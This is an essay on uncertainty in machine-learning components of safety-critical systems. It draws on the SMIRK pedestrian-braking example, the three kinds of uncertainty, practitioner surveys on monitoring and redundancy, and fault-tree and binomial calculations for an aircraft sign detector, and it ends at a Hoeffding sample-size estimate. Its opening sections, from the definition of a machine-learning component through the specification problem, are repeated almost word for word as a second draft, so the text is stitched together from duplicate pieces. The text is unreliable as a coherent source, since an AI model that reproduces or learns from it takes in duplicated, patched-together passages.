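# Uncertainty in machine-learning components: when it matters for safety, and whether to accept or reduce it

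## What uncertainty in a machine-learning component is, and what has to be decided

A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system. It consists of a model trained on data and the processing that prepares the model's input and interprets its output. Engineers use such components for tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as recognising a person in a camera image. The components often do these tasks well, but they also make mistakes, and their developers usually cannot say exactly when or how often. Uncertainty here means a lack of knowledge about whether the component's output is correct, and engineers express it as a probability where they can. Whoever builds the component into a car, an aircraft or a medical device has to judge whether that uncertainty endangers something the whole system must guarantee, usually safety, and then decide what to do about it.

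### A pedestrian detector and a brake

One example is SMIRK, an emergency braking function for a simulated car, which Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built and documented in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A radar tracks objects ahead, and when the time to collision with one of them falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check for physically impossible detections, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes these checks, the car brakes. The component consists of the two networks and the rules. The system also includes the radar, the camera, the braking logic and the car.

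ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines the basic vocabulary of safety. Harm is injury, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from risk that is not tolerable, so a safe system can still carry some tolerable risk.

SMIRK can fail in two hazardous ways, by missing a pedestrian or by braking when none is there. If it misses a pedestrian, someone may well die, but the driver can still brake. Needless braking is likely to cause somewhat less severe harm, but the driver has no chance to counteract it. Making the detector more cautious about one hazard tends to make the other worse.

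The tolerable level of risk depends on society and on the application. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) contrasts road traffic, with hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, with commercial aviation, which has tens. Engineers turn the tolerable level into a safety target, which is the highest allowed probability that the system causes a harmful event, usually per hour or per use.

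A limit on the component's errors is different from an allowed rate of harm. Borg and colleagues required the detector to miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and to report a false pedestrian in at most 0.1 per cent of images. The camera delivers ten images a second, so a detector that misses a pedestrian in one image may still detect them in another. Not all the limits were derived from an allowed rate of harm. The team took the 93 per cent threshold for overall accuracy from an example in published guidance and then confirmed it by testing.

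### Why nobody can check the detector against a full specification

Conventional safety engineering for software starts from a complete description of what each part must do, and engineers then check the part against it. ISO 26262, the main international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, assumes that such a description is available. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, asked what the description would be for recognising a pedestrian. Rules capture a human category like this only in part, and people need examples for the rest. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) considers the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", but this still requires a definition of "person" and leaves open how to treat someone on a skateboard. SMIRK's developers limited their design to upright people, which excludes a person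 lying on the road.

Salay and Czarnecki reject treating the training set as the specification, I think for good reason. A training set covers only its own members, whereas a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs. The training set also may not represent conditions on the road, and it tends to contain few of the rare cases that matter most for safety.

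## What uncertainty in a machine-learning component is, and what has to be decided

A machine-learning component is a part of a larger system that consists of a model trained on data and the processing that prepares the model's input and interprets its output. Engineers use such components for tasks that nobody knows how to write rules for, such as recognising a person in a camera image. The components are often good at these tasks, but they also make mistakes, and their developers usually cannot say exactly when or how often. Uncertainty here means not knowing whether the component's output is correct, and engineers express it as a probability where they can. Whoever builds the component into a car, an aircraft or a medical device has to judge whether that uncertainty endangers something the whole system must guarantee, usually safety, and then decide what to do about it.

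### A pedestrian detector and a brake

SMIRK, an emergency braking function for a simulated car, is a plain example. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built it and documented it in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. A radar tracks objects ahead. When the time to collision with one of them falls below four seconds, the software passes the latest camera image to a neural network that detects pedestrians. If the network finds one, a second network checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a few hand-written rules check for physically impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes. The component is the two networks and the hand-written rules. The system is the component plus the radar, the camera, the braking logic and the car.

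ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write standards, defines the basic vocabulary of safety. Harm is injury, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe system can still carry some tolerable risk.

SMIRK has two hazards. If it misses a pedestrian, someone may well die, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for a "ghost", a pedestrian who isn't there, the likely harm is somewhat less severe, but the driver has no chance to counteract it. Tuning the detector to miss fewer pedestrians tends to produce more ghosts.

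The tolerable level of risk depends on society and on the application. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) contrasts road traffic, which kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, with commercial aviation, which kills tens. Engineers turn the tolerable level into a safety target, which is the highest allowed probability of a harmful event, usually per hour or per use.

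A limit on the component's errors is different from an allowed rate of harm, and need not be derived from one. Borg and colleagues required the detector to miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres, and to keep false positives per image within 80 metres to 0.1 per cent. The camera delivers ten images a second, so the detector may miss a pedestrian in one image but detect them in another. For overall accuracy, the team took a threshold of 93 per cent from an example in published guidance, then checked by testing that it suited SMIRK.

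### Why nobody can check the detector against a full specification

In conventional software safety engineering, engineers start with a complete description of what each part must do, then check the part against it. ISO 26262, the main international standard for functional safety in road vehicles, assumes that such a description is available. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) asked what the description would be for recognising a pedestrian. Rules capture a human category like this only in part, and people need examples for the rest. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) works through the dictionary definition, "a person going on foot", which leaves "person" undefined and doesn't settle how to treat someone on a skateboard. SMIRK's developers limited it to upright people, so it isn't designed to recognise a person lying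 on the road.

Salay and Czarnecki reject treating the training set as the specification, because it covers only its own members, whereas a specification covers a potentially infinite set of inputs. The training set also may not represent conditions on the road, and it tends to hold few of the rare cases that matter most for safety. They also estimated how much the lack of a specification limits verification and testing, by going through the methods that ISO 26262 recommends and weighting each by how strongly the standard recommends it. Without a specification, about half of the methods of each kind no longer apply, even if engineers can read the implementation. With a specification but an unreadable network, three quarters of the verification methods no longer apply, while testing is barely affected.

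*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) proposes that developers specify the data as a partial remedy. Borg and colleagues did this, writing down what would make their images relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Reviewers can usefully check the data against such a list, but the list still does not specify every image the camera might take. Developers therefore have to count errors and argue from the counts. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) likewise concludes that assurance will need statistical arguments about the failures that remain. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), a specification on the safety of AI in cars, reflects the same difficulty. Its drafters considered it impossible to write detailed requirements for so many uses of a fast-moving technology, and they concentrated on helping each project build its own argument.

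### Three kinds of uncertainty

Counting a machine-learning component's errors leaves different kinds of uncertainty, and more counting helps with only some of them. In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023), who work at the engineering company Bosch, use an imaginary universe of two planets to explain the differences.

*Aleatory* uncertainty is the randomness that remains under a given model. An observer who has only a record of how often each planet appears in each region of space can give only a probability for where a planet is now. *Epistemic* uncertainty is a known lack of knowledge. The observer knows that the recorded frequencies are slightly off because they come from a finite number of observations. *Ontological* uncertainty is complete ignorance of something relevant, such as a third planet that the observer's model doesn't include.

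Their next example, part of a fault analysis extended to cover uncertainty, is a camera whose developers expect only cars and pedestrians. In their illustrative figures, 60 per cent of the objects on the road are cars and 30 per cent are pedestrians, and the uncertainty about which comes next is aleatory. When the object is a pedestrian, the classifier is right with probability 0.90 and wrong with probability 0.05. The remaining 0.05 is epistemic uncertainty. It represents what the developers do not know about the classifier's performance, so the true hit rate lies somewhere between 0.90 and 0.95. The last 10 per cent of objects are neither cars nor pedestrians, and this share represents ontological uncertainty. No data on cars and pedestrians could supply that figure, but including "something else" in the analysis at least makes the developers consider what the system would do.

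More data does not reduce aleatory uncertainty. It can make the estimated probabilities more precise, but the variability remains (*Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management*, 2026). A different model may remove the uncertainty, though. For example, an observer who uses Newton's laws instead of a record of the planets' positions can calculate where the planets will be. Fauriat (2026), in *The frame problem in quantitative practice*, concludes that, in general, the line between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty depends on where the analyst chose to stop refining the analysis. For SMIRK, a pedestrian half hidden behind a signpost may be ambiguous in one image and obvious in the next five.

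Epistemic uncertainty is, in most textbooks, precisely the part that more data reduces. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proved that this depends on where the data comes from. Suppose that all training data comes from place A, where the labels are coin flips. At place B the label equals a hidden bit J, which has no influence on anything at A. The standard measure of epistemic uncertainty is the mutual information between J and the label Y that the developer wants to predict at B, given the n training examples Dₙ. Here it is

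EU(n) = I(J; Y | Dₙ) = log 2, for every n.

That is one full bit of uncertainty. A million more examples from A would not reduce it, but a single example from B would remove it. Young also covers the case where a small fraction η of the data comes from B. The developer then needs on the order of 1/η examples before the data helps much. The construction is artificial, but a detector trained only on clear-day images is in a similar position, because its developers could double their collection of sunny images and learn almost nothing about fog.

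With ontological uncertainty, more of the same data can do harm, because it raises confidence in a model that lacks something decisive. What falls outside the specification is simply absent and, in Fauriat's words, "does not appear as wider error bars". In *Position*, Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) trained five networks on photographs of animals and vehicles, then mixed photographs of house numbers into the test. Disagreement among the networks, which developers often read as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, was not systematically higher on the house numbers. Such disagreement reflects a conflict between hypotheses that the networks already represent, so it cannot reveal a hypothesis missing from all five. Data can help here only if it comes from outside the model's assumptions, for instance from field observation, and if someone then changes the model.

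The three labels have spread to safety assurance, where *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) uses them to sort reasons for doubting a safety argument. They are less settled in machine learning. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) shows that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several different mathematical quantities, and proposes starting from the decision instead. Uncertainty is then the expected loss of the best available action, given one's current beliefs. For a brake, suppose p is the probability that a pedestrian is there, M is the loss from failing to brake for one, and G is the loss from braking for nothing. Braking has an expected loss of (1 − p)G and not braking has one of pM, so the uncertainty is the smaller of the two. The same p can therefore matter little in one system and a great deal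 in another. The proposal does not address ontological uncertainty, since p covers only what the model includes, but it ties aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to consequences, as engineers need.

### Safety as low risk and low ignorance

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defines safety as the minimisation of both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events, a definition taken from earlier work in engineering. An unwanted outcome counts as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold. Risk is the expected severity of harm when the probabilities are known. There is epistemic uncertainty when they are unknown or only partly known.

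Varshney's target is the usual recipe for training, which picks the model h with the lowest average error over m examples:

R(h) = (1/m) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where L measures how far the prediction h(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ. This takes care of risk up to a point. But the examples may come from different conditions than those in operation. They may be absent from large regions of possible inputs, where the model's answers then depend on assumptions built into the method. A system that meets only a few cases may do far worse on them than the average suggests. And L measures distance from the right answer, which is not the same as injury.

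Varshney's definition differs from ISO/IEC's when two detectors have the same estimated miss rate, one measured on a thousand test images and the other on a million. Judged by the estimates alone, they carry equal risk, but under Varshney's definition the second is safer. Some decision theorists would object, as Varshney acknowledges, that probability can express every kind of uncertainty, so a careful estimate of risk already includes it. A more practical problem is that the definition has separate terms for risk and uncertainty but no rule for trading one off against the other. Varshney recommends models that people can interpret, even at some loss of measured accuracy, and so accepts more known error in return for less unknown error, but leaves the engineer to decide how much more. "Minimise" also sets no stopping point, unlike ISO/IEC's "tolerable", and a developer who wants to leave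 some uncertainty in place will need one.

### Four means, and two senses of "tolerate"

Gansch and Adee sort the available responses into four groups, a scheme they adapted from an older taxonomy of ways to handle faults in computer systems.

| Means | What engineers do | In the braking case |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Avoid complexity; restrict the operating domain, meaning the conditions in which the system is meant to work | Allow only clear days, rural single-lane roads and speeds up to 70 km/h |
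| Removal | Find and close gaps in knowledge, by analysis during design or observation in use | Record missed pedestrians, then extend the data and the model |
| Tolerance | Use redundant parts, or parts that detect their own uncertainty | Add a second sensor; reject images unlike the training data |
| Forecasting | Estimate the uncertainty present now and likely later | Decide from the estimated miss rate whether to release |

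Their rule of thumb is that prevention comes first, because it makes further measures unnecessary. ISO/IEC similarly ranks inherently safe design ahead of guards and warnings, because experience shows that even well-designed guards fail and people ignore instructions. Prevention, however, makes a system less useful. SMIRK's operating domain has no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, which keeps the safety case manageable but leaves very few places where the car can drive.

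Gansch and Adee do not expect prevention and removal to be enough on open roads, and they call for tolerance to cope with unforeseen scenarios. But they also write that tolerance can hardly cope with ontological uncertainty, because designers can only put into a system what they know. For ontological uncertainty, they favour removal during use. The two statements about tolerance are consistent only if "unforeseen" means new combinations of familiar things. A second detector that shares the developers' model offers little protection against something wholly absent from that model.

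The word "tolerance" has two senses. Gansch and Adee use it for an active measure, as in the engineering phrase "fault tolerance", which Salay and Czarnecki explain as living with faults while preventing them from causing failures. A designer who adds a redundant camera is tolerating uncertainty in that sense. In the language of risk, to tolerate means to accept, and ISO/IEC treats "tolerable risk" and "acceptable risk" as synonyms. The second sense applies when deciding whether to accept or reduce uncertainty. A developer accepts, or tolerates, uncertainty by leaving it as it is and justifying that decision. Adding the redundant camera counts as reducing the uncertainty, or at least its effect on the system.

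### Two questions and four views

Developers first have to decide whether the uncertainty in the component matters for the property that the system must have. If it does, they have to decide whether to accept or reduce it, and how.

There are four main views on how to answer:

- Developers should accept the uncertainty when they can show that the system meets its safety target all the same.
- They should reduce it before deployment, with more data, better tests or a narrower operating domain.
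- They should have the system estimate its uncertainty during operation and respond, for example by slowing down or looking again.
- They should surround the component with redundant components, checks and fallbacks, so that its errors need not become the system's.

Rueß and Burton (2022) lean towards the third view in *Safe AI*, which also uses emergency braking as its example. They accept that restricting the component's role or adding a conventional backup channel can work, but think it does so only for a fairly small class of systems. In practice, people combine these views. Borg and colleagues, for example, narrowed the operating domain, added a run-time check for unfamiliar images, and accepted a miss rate of up to 7 per cent at close range.

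## What practitioners report doing

In surveys and interviews about machine-learning components, engineers report using redundant models, monitoring, retraining and human review. Researchers have mostly asked which measures people adopt. They have collected very little data on whether the measures worked, or on how often teams considered the uncertainty and decided to accept it.

### What software architects choose

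Serban and Visser (2021), in *Adapting Software Architectures to Machine Learning Challenges*, came closest to asking the question directly. They first narrowed 4,200 literature search results to 42 articles that described challenges or solutions based on data or experience, and from these they identified 18 challenges in designing software around machine-learning components. They then interviewed ten practitioners at ten organisations, who added two challenges and nearly half of the solutions on the final list. Finally, 48 software architects each picked a recent project and marked the solutions they had adopted for each challenge.

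One of the challenges was the "inherent uncertainty" that machine-learning components bring to a system. To address it, the architects most often chose n-versioning, which means running several versions of a model and comparing or combining their outputs. Uncertainty metrics that engineers build in and monitor ranked second, and interpretable models or human intervention ranked third. N-versioning also ranked second for two related challenges.

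| Challenge | Most often chosen | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Components bring uncertainty to the system | N-versioning | Uncertainty metrics and monitoring | Interpretable models or human intervention |
| Components fail silently | Monitoring of metrics, with alerts | N-versioning | Interpretable models |
| Components are opaque | Recording as much as possible of what the system does | N-versioning | Interpretable models |

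The ranking is weaker evidence for redundancy than it seems. Serban and Visser dropped every solution that fewer than 5 per cent of respondents selected and ranked the rest by votes. The ranking doesn't show how many votes each solution got, so the top one could have been chosen by thirty architects or by six.

The n-versioning label is also broad. Some interviewees mentioned ensembles, which are sets of models whose outputs a program combines, and Serban and Visser filed these under n-versioning because the idea is similar. But developers often build an ensemble simply to raise accuracy, by training the same kind of model several times on much the same data. Using two pedestrian detectors from separate teams, with a rule for what the car does when they disagree, is a different and more expensive approach, but an architect using either one would have ticked the same box.

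Fewer than 5 per cent used self-adaptation, in which a system changes its own structure or behaviour during operation. Serban and Visser suspect that such techniques either don't fit or are still academic prototypes. Uncertainty metrics ranked second, so architects seem more willing to measure uncertainty than to let a system adapt to it. Some may use simpler responses, such as switching to a cautious mode, without calling them self-adaptation.

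One respondent ruled out n-versioning because of tight performance constraints. Performance mattered to the others too. Scalability and hardware limits were among the main factors in design decisions in both the interviews and the survey, while respondents didn't consider robustness critically important. So an architect may have adopted a measure from the list for reasons largely unrelated to uncertainty.

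Most of the respondents probably did not have a safety target to meet. Serban and Visser recruited through their own contacts, LinkedIn and Reddit, and over half of the architects worked for technology organisations. None of the ten interviewees reported regulatory restrictions, although one worked for a medical organisation and another in transport. A team that has to satisfy a certification authority might rank the same measures quite differently.

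The survey also has no data on results, such as a comparison of failures in systems with and without n-versioning. Respondents linked each group of solutions to attributes in a software quality standard and placed the solutions for uncertainty under fault tolerance, but this shows only what architects think the solutions are good for.

### When a model goes wrong in production

Abdelkader, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Robustness in ML-enabled Software Systems*, asked 30 people to pick their five main challenges with models in production. Nineteen picked silent failure, where a model gives a wrong answer without raising an error or warning. Lack of transparency and data unlike the training data got 17 votes each, unpredictable output got 15, and "model uncertainty" got 12.

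Twelve is probably an undercount. Each respondent had only five choices, and some may have picked silent failure or unpredictable output instead of uncertainty. These are largely the same complaint if uncertainty means not knowing whether an output is correct. The respondents also rated "model uncertainty" among the hardest terms to understand and communicate, so they may not all have meant the same thing by it.

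Nineteen respondents said they usually learned from users that a model was misbehaving, while 16 named monitoring tools and seven named system crashes. Relying on user reports may be good enough for a shopping app, but users of an emergency brake would report the problem only after an accident. When a model deviates from its normal behaviour, 21 respondents thought retraining was appropriate, 17 chose alerts, 16 chose more monitoring and log analysis, and ten would replace the model. These are opinions about what should be done, and respondents may act differently under a deadline.

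Abdelkader and colleagues were also testing their own protocol, which wraps a model in checks for bad inputs, unfamiliar data and deliberate attacks. They recruited whoever they could reach through professional networks, and 33 of the 85 people who consented finished the questionnaire. Before seeing an example of the protocol at work, 43 per cent agreed that input validation was essential; afterwards, 70 per cent agreed that it was effective. The two questions differ, but Abdelkader and colleagues think the example swayed people, which is a reason for caution about everything else the respondents endorsed.

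A larger survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), covers monitoring in more detail. It had 91 respondents in 11 countries, about a third of them in Pakistan, and 77 per cent monitored their systems in production. It also cites an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most production models go unmonitored. These results can both be true because the first is a share of practitioners and the second a share of models. An engineer who monitors one model out of five counts as monitoring in the first but adds four unmonitored models to the second. People who monitor are also more likely to answer a questionnaire about monitoring, which may raise the 77 per cent figure.

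How these practitioners respond to a problem depends on its type. For poor model performance, they retrain, adjust the training settings or roll back to an earlier version. They also mention redundancy, but as a way to maintain uptime, so that when one service crashes, another takes over. *Hierarchical Fallback Architecture for High Risk Online Machine Learning Inference* (2025) likewise describes redundant and fallback models as an emerging architecture, citing studies with professionals, and recommends them for times when the main model is down. A spare copy of the same model keeps the service running through a crash, but it will repeat the model's mistakes, such as taking a pedestrian for a signpost. Reports that practitioners "use redundancy" may therefore have nothing to do with preventing wrong answers.

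Repairs are also slow. Finding and fixing a problem took one to two days for 44 per cent of respondents, and from three days to more than a week for about 40 per cent. SMIRK, the simulated emergency brake, runs its detector when a collision is less than four seconds away. Monitoring of this kind can improve the next version of a detector, but it is too slow to correct the current decision, so the system also needs a response that works without an engineer.

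For *On Misbehaviour and Fault Tolerance in Machine Learning Systems* (2021), Myllyaho, Raatikainen and colleagues interviewed five experienced software architects about such responses. According to their summary, published by the University of Helsinki, architects monitor the inputs and their distribution, enforce rules on which outputs are acceptable, use several specialised models to cope with changing conditions, and keep a simple default output for when something fails. SMIRK uses the first two practices, in its check for unfamiliar images and its rule against flying pedestrians.

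The default output is harder to use in SMIRK, an emergency braking system, because both braking and not braking can injure someone, whereas a shopping site whose recommendation model fails can harmlessly show everyone the bestsellers. In other systems, a person is the natural fallback. *We have to realise that machine learning models cannot be trusted*, an article from the Finnish research institute HIIT, quotes Myllyaho on computed tomography, where a model may misidentify something in a scan and the question is "when to ask a human to take a look".

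Myllyaho and colleagues found that architects don't widely acknowledge the role of these patterns, which they attribute mainly to the field's immaturity. Five interviews can show that a pattern exists but not how common it is. The research is also from 2021, before generative models became ordinary components. By 2025, Naveed's respondents named generative AI more often than any other technique, and many monitored such systems by hand because they couldn't find suitable tools.

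### Where safety is at stake

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary software. Education was the most common field among Naveed's respondents, and health and fitness apps were the most common named type among Abdelkader's. *Managing Sources of Uncertainty in Utilizing AI in Development and Deployment* (Lowe, Ulan and colleagues, 2025) does address safety-critical autonomous systems. Naveed and colleagues also summarise ten earlier interviews with people who work on machine learning in safety-critical systems. The interviewees named four obstacles to monitoring: decisions that nobody can explain, unclear run-time checks, the computing power monitors need, and safety standards that offer little technical guidance.

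The interviewees came mainly from five companies and included two academic researchers. Several of them struggled to say what a monitor should check. They could get a confidence score from the model, but didn't know which score they needed or how it related to correct behaviour. Four described the model as a black box, so they couldn't work out how an error inside it would spread. In one case, the model was a black box because the supplier wouldn't share the details.

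Six interviewees also complained that data requirements on variety or completeness were missing. For example, an instruction to collect images "under varying weather conditions" doesn't specify how many should show darkness, rain or snow. Without such a requirement, a team trying to reduce uncertainty before deployment can't tell when it has collected enough data.

One interviewee pointed out that a car has little computing power to spare, so a monitor has to use very little of it. The same constraint led one of Serban and Visser's architects to rule out n-versioning. The interviewee also reported that the system detects a smaller share of real objects when every detection has to pass a second check. For SMIRK, that would mean fewer false detections but more missed pedestrians. Another interviewee objected to the habit of moving responsibility for safety from the model to the monitor, and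 wanted it to rest on both together.

Half of the interviewees said the safety standards they used gave no suitable guidance for developing models. One explained that ISO 26262 covers how many faults per hour are acceptable in hardware, but gives no failure rates for software and prescribes a process instead. An engineer arguing that a detector's error rate is low enough therefore has no figure in the standard to compare it with.

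The interviewers asked specifically about difficulties, and the companies helped choose the interviewees. The ten accounts are good evidence of what can go wrong in a safety-critical project, but they can't show how many projects have these problems or how many have solved them.

### How teams judge the amount of uncertainty

Most of the practitioners in Naveed's survey who track a model's performance use statistical metrics and thresholds. The system raises an alert when, for example, accuracy falls below a set value. Respondents found the thresholds hard to choose and complained of fatigue from false alarms. Setting a threshold also means accepting some uncertainty, because it treats a certain level of error as needing no action. The survey has no figures on how respondents chose their thresholds.

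*Statistical Confidence in Functional Correctness* (2026) offers a more formal method, which includes resampling the test results many times to estimate how much a measured score might vary by chance. The experts who evaluated it said it would fill a gap in current quality checks. One supported it as a way to "bring the discussion of quality thresholds into the process", which suggests that this discussion doesn't always happen now. The experts said they intended to use the method, so their approval is not yet evidence that it leads to better decisions.

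For whole systems, the closest evidence comes from people who write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or secure. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 of them about how they judge whether such an argument deserves confidence. Many methods exist for assessing that confidence, but the researchers note that little is known about their use in practice, and that practitioners are often left asking whether they are confident in their case's claims.

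The interviews were not specific to machine learning, and confidence in an argument differs from a detector's error rate. They are still relevant because the practitioners interviewed are the people who would have to turn that error rate into a claim about the whole system. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) takes the interviews as evidence of significant doubt that anyone can obtain a reliable absolute probability for a safety case. It nevertheless applies a numerical method, Assurance 2.0, to an AI safety case, on the grounds that comparisons between parts of an argument can inform a decision to deploy even if the absolute figure can't. At most two of the 19 practitioners had named Assurance 2.0 as a way to gain confidence.

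### Whether acceptance is a decision

A team that deliberately accepts uncertainty can end up with the same system as a team that never considered it. Serban and Visser's questionnaire listed actions an architect might take, so it had no obvious option for an architect who had concluded that the uncertainty was tolerable. They report figures for two other challenges: 23 per cent of respondents had no strategy for tracing decisions back to models, and 22 per cent had none for managing mixed teams. A similar figure for uncertainty would not have shown how many had accepted it deliberately, because "no strategy" covers both a considered decision and an oversight.

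*Talking About the Assumption in the Room* (Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 22 machine-learning practitioners about the assumptions behind their work. It found that people often form assumptions independently of one another, deal with them partly in reaction to events, and record them "nebulously". Teams that accept uncertainty in a component rely on such assumptions, for example that its miss rate is low enough or that fog will be rare. If they record these vaguely or not at all, nobody can later check whether the assumptions still hold.

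## Accepting uncertainty that fits within the system's safety target

Whether a miss rate of 10 per cent is acceptable depends on the system's safety target. Developers can first work out how often the system may cause harm, then how much of that allowance the machine-learning component may use. If the component's errors fit within its share, the developers can leave them in place and use the calculation as justification. The calculation also gives reviewers something to check, which they often lack because practitioners record their assumptions vaguely or not at all.

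### Why the same error rate can be fine or far too high

The TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics in Munich studied a neural network that reads runway signs from camera images. Aviation grades the rigour of development from level A, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic, to level E, for functions whose failure has no effect on safety. With the same type of network, the level a system needs depends on its role. It needs level D if it only announces signs to a pilot who remains in full charge, level C if it also stops the aircraft at "do not enter" signs and the pilot can override it, and level A or B if it is in an unmanned aircraft that moves around the airport on its own.

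Safety also depends on how often a component has a chance to fail. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a detector that fails on one obstacle in 1,000. In a city, where a car might meet an obstacle every minute, the detector would fail about once every 17 hours. On country roads, with one obstacle an hour, it would fail once every 1,000 hours.

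Delseny and colleagues then compare the model's uncertainty with the system's acceptable risk. When the uncertainty is much higher, careful engineering of the model cannot make the system safe, so the designers need protection that does not depend on the model. When the two are similar, the model's errors and ordinary engineering faults must together fit within the acceptable risk. When the uncertainty is much lower, the developers can concentrate on ordinary engineering faults.

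This is the best argument for starting from the system. A team that skips the comparison might spend a year improving a detector that was already good enough, or release one that is a thousand times worse than the target allows. The comparison also shows when the team can stop improving the detector, which Varshney's definition of safety as minimising risk and uncertainty does not.

In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) estimated how often a perception system could fail to see the vehicle ahead and still be as safe as human drivers on German motorways. Human drivers there have an accident with severe or fatal injuries about once in 130,000 hours. A miss causes a collision only in some situations, such as when the car is closing in on a slower vehicle, and drone recordings of traffic suggested that these make up about a fifth of driving time. The system could therefore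 have one severe miss in roughly 26,000 hours. The academic detector they tested had severe misses in 17 images within 1.4 hours of recordings, which is too many to accept on these grounds. The method assumes that misses and dangerous situations are unrelated, but heavy rain could make both more likely.

### From the aircraft down to the sign detector

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) carries the calculation from the aircraft level down to a single camera image. The example is an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft, adapted from one analysed in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024). A forward-facing camera films the ground ahead, and a network processes the images to detect the No Entry signs that mark restricted areas. If the component confirms a sign, a controller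 alerts the crew. The system can also apply the brakes, but Pai analyses only the alert.

Pilots still watch for the signs themselves, so the alert is a second layer of protection. The safety assessment therefore rates a faulty alert as "minor", which in aviation means something like a slight loss of safety margin or a slightly higher workload for the crew. Official US guidance for small aeroplanes allows a minor failure once per 1,000 flight hours.

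Engineers divide this allowance among the parts by drawing a fault tree. They put the unwanted event at the top, write beneath it everything that could cause it, and repeat this for each cause. Here the top event is a malfunction of the alert. The cockpit warning system, a random hardware failure, or the braking controller could cause it. The controller could go wrong because the sign detector gave it a wrong output. Any one of these causes is enough, so their probabilities roughly add up, and each part can have only a share of the total.

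The assessment assumes that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two No Entry signs. Over such a flight, the allowance for the whole alert function is 4 in 1,000. The detector gets about a tenth of this, or 4 missed signs in 10,000 flights. The assessment then halves the detector's figure to 2 in 10,000 because there are two signs. Pai states the result as a limit per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs makes it in effect a limit per sign.

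Pai also corrected the earlier fault tree, which had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can be missing even when every part is switched on and working normally, because the network does not recognise the sign. Engineers used to hardware, where a missing output usually means a broken part, could easily overlook this.

### From missed signs to missed images

The component relies on more than one image. At the highest taxiing speed, 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 15 metres a second. The pilot needs three seconds to react, and the aircraft then needs about 20 metres to stop, so reacting and stopping take 66 metres in total. Detection has to begin at 85 metres, which leaves about 1.2 seconds, enough for twelve images at ten images a second.

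In Pai's design, the component confirms a sign when the network detects it in at least six of the twelve images, in any order. It therefore misses the sign when the network fails on seven or more. Suppose that the network misses each image with probability p, and that a miss in one image makes a miss in the next neither more nor less likely. The binomial formula then gives the probability of missing the sign:

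P(missed sign) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7, 8, …, 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to pick which i of the twelve images are the misses. For p = 0.1, exactly seven misses have a probability of 4.7 in 100,000 and exactly eight have 0.3 in 100,000. Nine or more add almost nothing. The total is 5.0 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit.

The network could miss up to about 12.4 per cent of images before the probability of missing a sign reached 2 in 10,000. Pai requires the network to miss no more than 10 per cent, to leave a margin. This requirement can be traced to the limit on the probability of missing a sign, unlike the 93 per cent accuracy threshold that SMIRK's developers took from published guidance.

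The result depends heavily on how many detections the component needs to confirm a sign, as the same formula shows:

| Detections needed, out of 12 | Signs missed if the network misses 10% of images | Highest miss rate per image within the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 in 100,000 | 17.2% |
| 6 | 5.0 in 100,000 | 12.4% |
| 7 | 54 in 100,000 | 8.3% |

A lower threshold looks better in every row, but it also makes it easier for the component to confirm a sign that isn't there. Pai considers only situations in which a sign is present, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The requirements also depend on the formula. Dmitriev and colleagues had used a different approximation, so they required five detections and allowed a miss rate of 19 per cent. Those values give 4 missed signs in 10,000 under the binomial formula, which is twice the limit.

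### How many images to test

Developers can only estimate the network's true miss rate from a sample of images. To find how many they need, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average over n independent samples lies further than ε from the true average:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

Pai wants this chance to be at most 1 in 1,000. For ε, the calculation uses 0.012, which is half the gap between the required 10 per cent and the tolerable 12.4 per cent. Solving for n gives

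n ≥ ln(2/0.001) / (2 × 0.012²) ≈ 26,393.

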